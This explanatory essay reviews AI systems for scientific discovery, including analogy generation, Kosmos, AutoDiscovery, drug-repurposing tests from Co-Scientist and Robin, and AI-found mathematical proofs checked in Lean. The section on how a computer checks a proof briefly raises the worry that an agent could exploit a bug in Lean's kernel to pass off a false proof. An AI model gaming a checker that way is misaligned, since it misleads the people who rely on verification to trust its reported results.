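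One system takes a description of a research problem and calls a language model twice. In the first call, the model lists the objects in the problem and the relations between them, then finds a problem in another field with matching relations. In the second, it uses the match to look for a method that the other field already has. One example starts from an implant that releases a cancer drug into the body. The model matched the implant to a leaking underground tank, the drug to a pollutant, and the healthy tissue to protected groundwater. In both cases, a fixed source releases a substance that spreads through uneven material. Environmental engineers have software that predicts where the pollutant will go, so the system proposed using it for the drug.

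*Do It Like Darwin* describes the best-documented case. Researchers asked the system for a way to predict the full spread of cells' responses to a drug, because their existing models learned only the average. The system drew an analogy between cells and consumers and borrowed a mixture model from economics, which represents a population as a mix of hidden groups.

A coding agent then built the method with little human guidance, and the researchers tested it on cell types that the model had not seen:

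| Method | Match to the average change in gene activity (higher is better) | Error in the predicted spread of responses (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 0.47 | 1.65 |
| Mixture model alone | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Both combined | 0.45 | 0.13 |

The borrowed method was nearly useless at predicting the average. It succeeded only when the researchers centred its groups on the existing method's prediction, which kept the accurate average and added a realistic spread. The improvement is large, but it comes from one of the six datasets in the benchmark. Statisticians use mixture models in many fields, including biology, so the analogy may have served mainly as a reminder of a standard tool.

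A second case is harder to explain that way. The system drew an analogy between chess and short strands of genetic material, which researchers develop as drugs. A knight is worth more on some squares than on others, and chess programs store these values in tables. Similarly, the effect of a short genetic pattern depends on where it sits in the strand. Adding tables of these position effects to a simple model improved its predictions on five of six datasets when the researchers split the data at random, and on all six when they split it another way.

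The method makes two model calls per idea and costs about two cents per problem, which is cheap enough for wide use. A language model judged 50 to 69 percent of the method's ideas to be new, depending on which model generated them. The share was 2 to 9 percent when the researchers simply asked for a solution, and 22 to 38 percent when they asked for a solution from another field without building an analogy.

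The analogy-based ideas were more novel but less often judged reasonable. Four researchers compared 50 pairs of ideas and called 67 percent of the analogy-based ones reasonable, against 86 percent of those drawn from other fields without an analogy. They also disagreed a good deal about which of the analogy-based ideas were reasonable.

Analogies usually fail because they leave something out. The system doesn't require every relation in the original problem to have a counterpart, so an analogy may lack one that matters. For example, a tumour can grow new blood vessels, which change how a drug spreads, while an aquifer has no similar process. Checking for such differences requires someone who knows both fields, but the method is most useful where few people do.

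Shen and colleagues chose one promising idea for each of four problems and built all four. The results show that some analogies work, but they don't show how many would.

### Searching stored data

Agents can also start from a dataset and look for patterns that nobody has reported. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Edison Scientific that takes a dataset and a broad objective, such as finding out why certain brain cells are vulnerable to ageing. In each cycle, the system runs up to ten tasks that analyse the data or search the literature. It adds the results to shared, structured notes and uses them to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and involves an average of 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. It ends with three or four reports, in which every statement links to the code or paper behind it.

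These links make the work much easier to check, but they don't show whether a result matters. Scientists who audited the reports found the interpretations less reliable than the calculations. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

In one analysis, Kosmos studied five genes near a DNA variant associated with type 2 diabetes. It had predicted that the variant affects the binding of twelve regulatory proteins, and it searched several databases for signs that any of them controls these genes. It found such a sign for one protein, with a p-value of 0.042. But without a correction for the number of tests, twelve independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46 percent of the time, even if none of the proteins had any effect. Other data did link one of the five genes to diabetes, so the idea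 may be right, but this test adds little support.

Kosmos also depends heavily on how the scientist words the objective, and two runs on the same data may not reach the same discoveries.

AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), needs no objective. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave it a dataset and let it test up to 500 hypotheses. For each one, its agents plan an analysis, write the code, run it and interpret the output. The system then scores the hypothesis by how much the result changes a language model's answers.

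To do this, the system prompts the model 30 times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, before showing it any result. Suppose the model answers yes 24 times. The system adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no, so that the estimate is never exactly 0 or 1, and gets 25/32, or 0.78. After the analysis, it shows the model the result and prompts it another 30 times. If the model now answers yes only 3 times, the system pools both rounds with the two imaginary answers and gets 28/62, or 0.45. The estimate has moved from above 0.5, which favours the hypothesis, to below 0.5, which counts against it, so the system records a surprise.

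The system pools the two rounds of answers because new evidence tends to override a language model's earlier answers. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan, which the model initially rated at 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers averaged 0.51, as if it had no prior knowledge of the subject. Pooling both rounds gave a more sensible 0.74.

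The original version measured surprise with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A revision in February 2026 replaced this with the change in the estimate (0.33 in the example), scaled by the largest possible change. It also replaced yes and no with five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true". With only yes and no, a model that only leans towards a claim may answer yes almost every time, which makes it look nearly certain.

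AutoDiscovery uses these scores to decide where to look next. Each new hypothesis branches from an earlier one. The system mostly extends branches that have already produced surprises, but it gives a bonus to branches it has seldom tried so that it doesn't search only one area. Across 21 datasets, this method found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than other search methods.

People with graduate degrees in science or engineering were also surprised by 67 percent of the results that the system scored as surprising. The figure was only 11 percent when the system searched by prompting the model directly to judge whether a hypothesis was surprising. The score therefore matches human surprise to some extent. But it measures the gap between the model's expectations and the output of an analysis, which can have causes other than a discovery. The model may lack knowledge of the field, the code may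 contain a bug, or the pattern may be a fluke, which is likely to occur at least once in 500 analyses of one dataset.

Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* (2026) reports on ten teams of University of Washington students who used the system. One team got a promising lead that periodic tests of a lithium battery's health may themselves wear the battery out. The evidence was only a correlation, and confirming that the tests cause the wear would take a controlled experiment.

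Another team gave the system 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor. About half of its hypotheses were illogical, and none was worth pursuing. It did much better with measurements from real reactor experiments, producing about 15 possible leads. The students concluded that the simulated data had made its results worse because it measures surprise against real-world behavior. That can't be the whole explanation, since a third team found an interesting exception to an old chemical rule in six million simulations of polymers.

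### Why a high score doesn't make an idea true

The scores can go wrong in both directions, by promoting false ideas and by burying true ones:

| System or method | What it rewards | A false idea can do well if | A true idea can do badly if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved papers | Distance from published work | Nobody has published it because it is wrong | It is a small but important step from a known result |
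| Co-Scientist | Winning debates before a language model | It has a persuasive explanation | The best evidence for it is not online |
| Analogy | A match with a distant field | The match omits a relation that matters | No other field has a similar problem |
| Kosmos | Often, statistical significance | One of many tests succeeds by chance | The dataset is too small to show the effect |
| AutoDiscovery | A change in a model's answers | The data or code contains an error | The model expected it already |

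A score like this can still be useful if true ideas tend to score higher than false ones. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to test some low-scoring ideas as well as high-scoring ones. They have mostly tested the high-scoring ones, which is a sensible way to look for discoveries but doesn't show how much the ranking helped.

### Retrieving the right data

All of these methods depend on the agent having the right papers or data. In a 2026 article published by Anthropic, Luebbert describes a test of whether agents can find the right data. Her team wrote 120 requests for genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database that virologists use to track outbreaks and design diagnostic tests. For each request, they worked out by hand how many sequences an agent should find.

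One request was for Ebola sequences from human patients in Africa, collected between January and 20 June 2014, with limits on length and quality. The correct number of sequences was 266. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, received the same request three times and returned 106, then 15, then 5.

Across all the requests, the average accuracy of six AI systems ranged from 16.9 to 91.3 percent, and newer models generally did better. The agents often interpreted the request correctly but stopped partway through a long list of results or applied a filter wrongly. These mistakes are easy to make because some of the database's filters work only on its website, so a program has to combine several sources to get the same result.

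The team then gave the agents a tool called gget virus, an ordinary program that carries out these steps the same way every time. Accuracy rose above 90 percent for every agent and reached 99.7 percent for the best, and most of the variation between runs disappeared. Luebbert thinks future models may manage without such a tool, but that a fixed program would still be cheaper and easier to check.

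To see how much the errors mattered, the team used the Ebola sequences to estimate when the outbreak began. Viruses collect mutations at a fairly steady rate, so researchers can compare sequences to estimate when their common ancestor existed. The complete set gave January 2014, which agrees with earlier research. One of the agent's sets gave 1922, which any virologist would reject. The set of 106 sequences gave April 2014, which is also wrong but looks plausible.

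That set contained no sequences from Guinea, which probably explains the later date. The common ancestor of some of the viruses can't be older than the common ancestor of all of them, so leaving out an early branch can only make an outbreak look younger. Leaving out a random sample of sequences would mostly have made the estimate less precise, but leaving out one country's sequences shifted it later, and the researcher couldn't have detected the shift from the remaining data.

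The errors could also affect treatment. The team checked whether Ebola viruses had mutated at the places where two antibody drugs attach. The first run came close to the correct answer, the second missed most of the mutations, and the third pointed to a different set of places. A researcher who saw only the second run might conclude that the drugs' targets hardly change.

Incomplete retrieval is especially harmful in a search for latent breakthroughs, because the argument for one usually includes a claim that something is missing from the literature. An agent that reports that no paper connects a drug to a disease may have found a real gap, or it may have stopped searching too early. AutoDiscovery's score could make this worse, since a dataset with a large part missing may well produce surprising results, and the system would then look for more of them.

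Small error rates also compound. If an agent needs five retrievals and has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, it will get all five right only about 59 percent of the time.

### What papers leave out

Gottweis and colleagues point out that Co-Scientist has access to few reports of failed experiments, because scientists publish them less often than successes. Better tools can't retrieve unpublished results, but experienced researchers often know about these failures anyway and use them to decide what to try. Without that knowledge, an agent may propose an experiment that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned.

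Unpublished failures also distort the evidence for published ideas. Suppose that twenty laboratories test a link that doesn't exist, and each counts a p-value below 0.05 as evidence for the link. On average, one will get such a result by chance. If only that laboratory publishes, an agent will find one paper in favour of the link and none against it, and may base a new hypothesis on the false result.

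In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that the text used to train language models also omits much of scientists' practical knowledge about how to carry out laboratory procedures and how those procedures go wrong. A methods section may give the temperature and concentration but not mention that shaking the flask too hard kills the cells.

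An agent that only reads and analyses still needs this knowledge to judge which results to trust. When two papers report conflicting results, a biologist who has used the technique may recognise one as a common artefact that an agent would treat as an ordinary measurement.

Scientists can supply some of the missing information. Co-Scientist lets them add their own hypotheses and reviews, so a researcher who remembers a failed experiment can mention it. Bisht and colleagues propose a central public register where researchers would record every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it. That would make future failures easier to find but would not recover those that laboratories have already left unpublished.

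## Which AI-proposed ideas have held up in the laboratory?

Most of the AI proposals that laboratories have tested are for drug repurposing, finding a new use for an existing drug. Published papers may already point to such uses. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) gives the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that blocks a protein called BRAF. Researchers knew how the drug acts by 2010, but they needed another ten years and a large drug screen to find that it protects hearing in mice. Because the protection comes directly from blocking BRAF, researchers could perhaps have predicted it from the literature.

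Repurposed drugs are also convenient to test, because a laboratory can buy the drug and add it to cells, and doctors already know a good deal about its safety. The best-documented tests involve Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse.

### Liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue after long-term damage, for example from alcohol or a viral infection. Doctors can sometimes treat the cause but have few ways to treat the scarring itself. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, wanted to know whether drugs that act on the epigenome might help. These drugs target the chemical marks and packaging that control which genes are active without changing the DNA sequence.

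Peltz's team, working with researchers at Google, asked Co-Scientist for hypotheses they could test. It suggested three targets for drugs, and the team tried five compounds against them. Peltz chose two more targets from the literature, with one compound for each. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, report these results:

| Target | Chosen by | Compounds tested | Did they block scarring? |
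|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC enzymes | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Yes |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | Yes, all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No, and it was toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No |

The team tested the drugs on liver organoids, tiny clusters of several kinds of human liver cell grown from stem cells. They had altered the stem cells so that any cell making collagen, the main material of scar tissue, would glow. They added each drug together with TGFβ, a signalling protein that makes the organoids scar, and measured the glow over the following days. They also counted cell nuclei, because a drug that kills cells would reduce the glow too.

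The team compared the treated organoids with healthy ones and with others given only TGFβ. Three drugs that had prevented scarring in the team's earlier work did so again, which suggests the assay was working.

Vorinostat, a cancer drug approved in the US, attracted the most attention. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes it as blocking "91% of a damage response". The figure refers to changes in how cells package their DNA, not to scarring. TGFβ changed the packaging around 636 genes, and vorinostat cut that number by 91 percent. One of the three older drugs cut it by 94 percent, and another prevented all the changes. The BRD4 inhibitor cut it by only 43 percent but also blocked scarring, so this measure is a poor guide to how well a drug works.

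### Did the AI choose better than Peltz?

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's did. That sounds like a clear win for the AI, but a system with no skill at all could easily have done as well. Suppose that two of the five targets work and that the AI's three are a random selection from the five. The chance that the first working target is among the AI's three is 3/5. If it is, the AI has two other picks among the four remaining targets, so the chance that the second is also among them is 2/4:

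3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10

Chance alone would therefore produce this result 30 percent of the time. Even if all three of the AI's targets had worked and neither of Peltz's had, the probability would have been 10 percent, so five picks were too few to provide strong evidence. With three times as many picks and the same success rates (six out of nine for the AI and none out of six for Peltz), the probability would fall to about 1.7 percent.

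Four of the AI's five compounds worked and neither of Peltz's two did, which would happen by chance one time in seven. That looks a little stronger than the result from counting targets, but three of the four successful compounds block the same protein, so they are closer to one success than to three.

The comparison may also have been uneven. Guan and colleagues describe Peltz's picks as "two other epigenomic targets", which suggests that he had to choose from the targets Co-Scientist hadn't picked. One of them, EZH2, was a reasonable choice, since drugs against it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. The lack of effect in the organoids means either that the mouse results don't carry over to humans or that the organoids failed to reproduce a real effect.

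The study provides much stronger evidence about the drugs' effects than about who is better at choosing drugs. The researchers imaged more than 16,000 organoids across all the treatments and repeated the main tests in several batches. Vorinostat and the BRD4 inhibitors seem to prevent scarring in these organoids.

Earlier experiments had already found that vorinostat reduced liver fibrosis in rodents. Guan and colleagues call this evidence very limited and say nobody had considered the drug as a treatment for the condition. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics disagrees. In Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, he describes all the drugs the AI identified as well-established antifibrotics and adds, "There is nothing new here." Co-Scientist seems to have done something useful by picking out a neglected lead from published research.

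The drugs are still a long way from use against fibrosis. The researchers added each drug together with TGFβ, so they tested whether it prevents scarring. Most patients already have scars when they see a doctor. The organoids also lack immune cells, which play a large part in many liver diseases. Guan and colleagues note that many earlier drugs looked promising before clinical trials but then proved unsafe or ineffective.

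### Acute myeloid leukaemia

Google's researchers also used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The system proposed existing medicines and some other compounds, and people chose which to test. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes how the researchers added the selected candidates to four leukaemia cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep alive indefinitely) and used a line of non-cancerous cells as a control.

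Some candidates inhibited the cancer cells at concentrations that doctors could use in patients. The compound KIRA6 was more active against the KG-1a cell line than against MOLM-13 or HL-60. The lines represent different subtypes of the disease, so KIRA6 might help only some patients. But one cell line per subtype isn't enough to tell, because two lines from the same subtype can also respond differently.

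Non-cancerous cells are a useful control because many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, and some of those would also be fatal to patients. But this control can't show whether Co-Scientist chose drugs well. To find out, the researchers would need to run the same test on drugs chosen another way, such as by a leukaemia specialist or at random from a list of cancer drugs. If a quarter of the drugs on such a list inhibited the leukaemia cells, a few successes would be unremarkable.

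A reader would also need to know how many candidates failed, but neither Thakur nor the journal *Nature*'s press release, *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2026), gives that number for the leukaemia tests. Both make clear that the drugs would need much more testing, first in the laboratory and then in patients.

### Robin and ripasudil

Robin was given less guidance than Co-Scientist. FutureHouse's researchers gave it only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision and has few treatments. Robin reviewed 151 papers and suggested ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease. A language model compared them in pairs, and the highest-ranked mechanism involved the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina. These cells keep the retina healthy partly by swallowing and breaking down debris, a process called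 phagocytosis. Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase it.

It then searched about 400 more papers and proposed 30 candidates, which human experts and a language model each ranked. On average, the model's top ten included 7.25 of the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as a random selection would. Because the researchers had used the experts' judgements to write the model's instructions, this agreement shows that a model can imitate those experts, but it doesn't show whether either can pick drugs that work.

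The researchers tested the top five candidates on ARPE-19, a standard line of human retinal cells. They gave the cells each drug for an hour, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later. Control cells received only DMSO, the solvent. Y-27632, which blocks ROCK enzymes, increased phagocytosis, the cells' swallowing of the beads. Robin used this result to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

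Robin calculated that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold compared with the solvent, while a human analyst calculated a 1.75-fold increase from the same measurements. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, apart from a correction for background signal that made little difference, so the gap remains unexplained. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Robin's conclusions, but in the 2025 preprint the human analysis confirmed only the direction of the effect, not its size.

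It also isn't clear that ripasudil is better than Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues tested each drug at the highest concentration they found in the literature, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. Ripasudil may have done better only because the cells received five times as much of it. The researchers acknowledge that a proper comparison would need several doses.

People did somewhat more of the work than FutureHouse's announcement describes. In that announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) write that Robin produced all the hypotheses, experiment choices and data analyses, and that people only carried out the physical experiments. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of the retina's light-sensing cells, which they swallow in the eye, but the researchers used beads because they were easier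 to get. The data analysis also depended heavily on instructions written by experts.

The two accounts also differ on how many candidates were tested in the first round. Ghareeb and colleagues report five, while Rodriques and colleagues report ten. The preprint's list of drug concentrations contains 21 substances. Since one candidate was a pair of drugs, ten candidates in each round would account for all 21, while five and then ten would account for only 16. If the higher figure is right, the preprint's main account leaves out five candidates, and readers can't calculate a hit rate without their results.

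### Was ripasudil an obvious idea?

Critics soon pointed out that other researchers had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. Ghareeb and colleagues had acknowledged this in part, noting that the earlier proposals concerned the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina, and similar conditions. They believe Robin was the first to suggest these drugs for the dry form, because of their effect on phagocytosis.

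The distinction matters medically because a drug that acts on blood vessels may do nothing for patients with the dry form. The two forms begin with similar changes but then diverge. But the new idea was only a short step from published work. One of the papers that Robin found had already reported that the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 increases phagocytosis in weakly phagocytic retinal cells from human donors. Others reported that phagocytosis is impaired in patients with macular degeneration. Swanson looked for this kind of chain, with a ROCK inhibitor as A, phagocytosis as B and dry macular degeneration as C.

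Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that specialists would already have seen the idea's promise. In Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, he calls its novelty the question "with which the value proposition rises and falls". FutureHouse's team replied that they knew of nobody who had proposed it and would have struggled to reach it without their agents. They conceded that it was not a "move 37", the move by the program AlphaGo that astonished expert Go players in 2016.

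Both sides may be right, because an idea can seem obvious to specialists once they hear it even though none of them has pursued it. Robin would be useful if it could reliably find such ideas, even if none were astonishing. But one example can't show that it finds them reliably, and the preprint gives no laboratory results for Robin's proposals for ten other diseases.

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the Robin study on 19 May 2026, alongside the Co-Scientist paper. According to an update from Rodriques and colleagues, the new version adds tests in retinal cells taken more directly from human tissue. This matters because cell lines can change a lot over years in the laboratory. The tests came from the same team, though, so they aren't an independent replication.

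The update also describes a compound called KL001, which seems to increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm. FutureHouse's team knows of nobody who had proposed that mechanism before. KL001 is therefore harder than ripasudil to dismiss as an obvious idea, but it is further from clinical use because nobody has given it to a human. Ripasudil has a safety record in the eye, but getting cells to swallow more beads over three hours does not show that it can slow a disease that develops over years. Nature Asia notes that both would need further preclinical tests and then clinical trials.

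### Checking Kosmos statement by statement

Kosmos, which analyses a dataset for up to 12 hours, writes whole reports, so its developers tested it differently. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists with relevant expertise to mark each one as supported or refuted. The scientists could not see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves.

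Overall, 79.4 percent of the statements were accurate, but the figure varied a great deal by type. The counts here follow from the published percentages:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

A discovery would usually be in the last row, because getting from a pattern in the data to a claim about how the world works takes some interpretation. About two in five of Kosmos's statements in that row were wrong. With only 19 statements, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent. Mitchener and colleagues also chose the three reports themselves, as representative examples, so other reports might be more or less accurate.

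In one analysis, Kosmos's interpretation went further than the data allowed. Researchers had cooled mice in a way that protected their brains from injury, then measured the chemicals in the brain. Kosmos and the researchers both found that cooling mainly affected nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and concluded that the cells were probably recycling old nucleotides. Kosmos then tried to rule out that the cells were also making new ones. The data could not settle this because they recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were producing it.

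Nine of Kosmos's top fifteen chemicals were also in the researchers' top fifteen, and their estimates of how much the top chemicals had changed were almost identical. Because both started from the same measurements, this agreement shows that Kosmos did the calculations correctly, but only a new experiment could show that the biological explanation is right.

Mitchener and colleagues report seven discoveries by Kosmos and describe four as new contributions. One of these is statistical evidence that high blood levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce scarring in the heart. An expert in the field checked each of the seven with a separate analysis. These checks are stricter than judging whether an explanation is plausible, but they don't show that raising a patient's SOD2 would protect the heart.

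Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one long run did work that would have taken them about six months. Its developers estimated 4.1 months, assuming that a scientist takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to complete an analysis. Neither estimate subtracts the time needed to find the wrong statements, which were about a fifth of the audited sample. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of the Co-Scientist project, told Google DeepMind that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. Readers who don't know which statements are wrong have to check every one that matters to the conclusion.

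### What happened to the other candidates?

The liver study is the most informative about failures, because it reports that one of the AI's targets and both of Peltz's failed. For most other proposals, outsiders can't tell whether a candidate failed or was never tested. Robin's researchers tested only the top five or ten of the 30 candidates from the first round, so nobody knows how the other 20 or 25 would have done.

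According to Clinical Laboratory International, both *Nature* papers call for better access to negative and unpublished results. The teams could supply some by publishing every candidate for each question, with the outcome of every test. Google DeepMind is also funding independent scientists to test hypotheses in the laboratory that its agents helped to produce. If those scientists publish every result, they could provide the first useful estimate of how often such proposals work outside the developers' own projects.

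The evidence so far is mostly individual successes. In an August 2026 review of the field, Zitnik accepts that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

### Why none of these is a breakthrough yet

The drug studies succeeded under similar conditions. Each began with a narrow question about one disease, and sometimes about one kind of drug. The candidates were mostly existing drugs, which the researchers could buy, and the assays produced results within hours or weeks. Each study also had an expert on hand to reject poor suggestions and adapt the experiment. Peltz had spent years developing liver organoids, and Ali Ghareeb, who worked on Robin, is an ophthalmologist.

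These conditions are sensible for a first test, but they also give an AI's proposals the best chance of success. Many important questions can't be studied under them. For example, a researcher studying how Alzheimer's disease begins can't reproduce decades of ageing in a short experiment in a dish. The results so far are little evidence of how well agents would do on such questions.

None of these results yet deserves to be called a breakthrough. Vorinostat and ripasudil passed laboratory tests, but each drug's link to the disease was already at least partly known, and nobody has shown that either helps patients with that disease. The leukaemia candidates are at a similar stage, and Kosmos's new findings still need experiments. Co-Scientist's explanation of how bacteria exchange genes and Claude's enzyme system may be more striking as science, but it is harder to say how new they are. Baricitinib,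 BenevolentAI's pick for COVID-19, got further than any of these drugs by succeeding in a clinical trial. Ripasudil may be the easiest of the new candidates to put through a trial, since doctors already know how to give it safely as an eye treatment.

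## Why has mathematics moved faster than the laboratory sciences?

While biologists were testing vorinostat and ripasudil on cells, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These results required no measurements, so mathematics provides the clearest evidence that large discoveries can come from existing knowledge. But a proof is far easier to check than a drug, so success in mathematics may not carry over to medicine.

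### Three results from late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles about colouring the points of a network. Every link between two points has a rule that allows exactly one colour at one end for each colour at the other.

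If some colouring obeys every rule, it can be found easily by trying each colour for one point and following the links until no rules clash. The conjecture is about puzzles where the best colouring breaks a few rules. It says that even when some colouring obeys 99 percent of the rules, finding one that obeys 1 percent is NP-hard if there are enough colours. This means that a fast method for finding one would also solve a huge class of problems that most experts believe have no fast solution. If the conjecture is true, then for many practical optimisation problems, it is also NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does.

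Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, began reading the paper that night. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of writing information so that a few spot checks reveal errors. The code was neither of the two she named as familiar, though she thought a more natural one might also work. People were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists heard rumours of the AI's proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

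On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains the hypothesis in terms of prime numbers. If each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes up to one million. There are actually 78,498, a difference of 129. The hypothesis is that this difference never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. For one million, the square root is 1,000.

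The proof adapts Sergei Stepanov's argument for an analogous problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses functions that vanish many times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge worked out where to look for one, and Claude built it from existing tools in another part of number theory. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports a number theorist's view that the proof draws on most of the field's work of the past 50 years. The proof also took months of guidance from an expert, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

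On 4 December, OpenAI posted six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be matched continuously to a sphere can also be matched smoothly, without creases. The model constructed a space for which only the continuous match exists.

It gave two proofs. One uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich a few years earlier. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) writes that this proof follows a research programme that Morrison had helped develop. The other uses monopoles, objects that mathematicians borrowed from physics.

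The lasagna proof comes closest to the kind of discovery Swanson had in mind, because both the tool and the problem had already been published. Unlike Swanson's pairs of literatures, they were not isolated from each other. Specialists already hoped to use the tool on the problem, and the hard part was making it work. The Unique Games proof is further from the literature because its central construction is new. Both results show that AI can do more than match one paper with another.

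Mathematics also makes it too easy to argue that existing literature contains undiscovered breakthroughs. Every theorem follows from axioms already in print, so any important theorem that nobody has yet stated is such a breakthrough by definition. In medicine, the published facts may or may not contain an undiscovered cure.

### How a computer checks a proof

All three results have formal proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can use, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Here is a very small theorem with its proof:

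```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (h₁ : A → B) (h₂ : B → C) : A → C :=
  fun a => h₂ (h₁ a)
```

The first line is the theorem that, for any statements A, B and C, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so the line takes a proof of A, called `a`, uses `h₁` to turn it into a proof of B, and uses `h₂` to turn that into a proof of C.

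A small program called the kernel then checks that the pieces fit. If somebody wrote `h₁ (h₂ a)` instead, the kernel would reject it, because `h₂` works only on a proof of B and `a` is a proof of A. The kernel applies the same kind of check to the Riemann proof, which originally filled about 17 million lines.

In Lean, an author can leave a gap by writing `sorry` in place of a proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, demonstrates this with a theorem that 2 = 2, but `sorry` would also work for 2 = 3. Lean records each `sorry` as an extra assumption, so anyone can find these gaps by listing a theorem's assumptions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the assumptions behind the Riemann proof and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

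The kernel itself can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner had never seen one try unless asked. The usual safeguard is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

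These checks are quick. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that one independent checker had accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof.

### What people still have to check

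Lean certifies that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and axioms, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If a careless author wrote "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", the formal statement would be false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as meaningful, but it would not accept any proof of it.

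A mistake that makes a formal statement too easy is more dangerous, because a valid proof could then prove the wrong thing. This was hardly a concern for the Riemann hypothesis, since its statement was already in Mathlib and experts had examined it. Other statements are much harder to read. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

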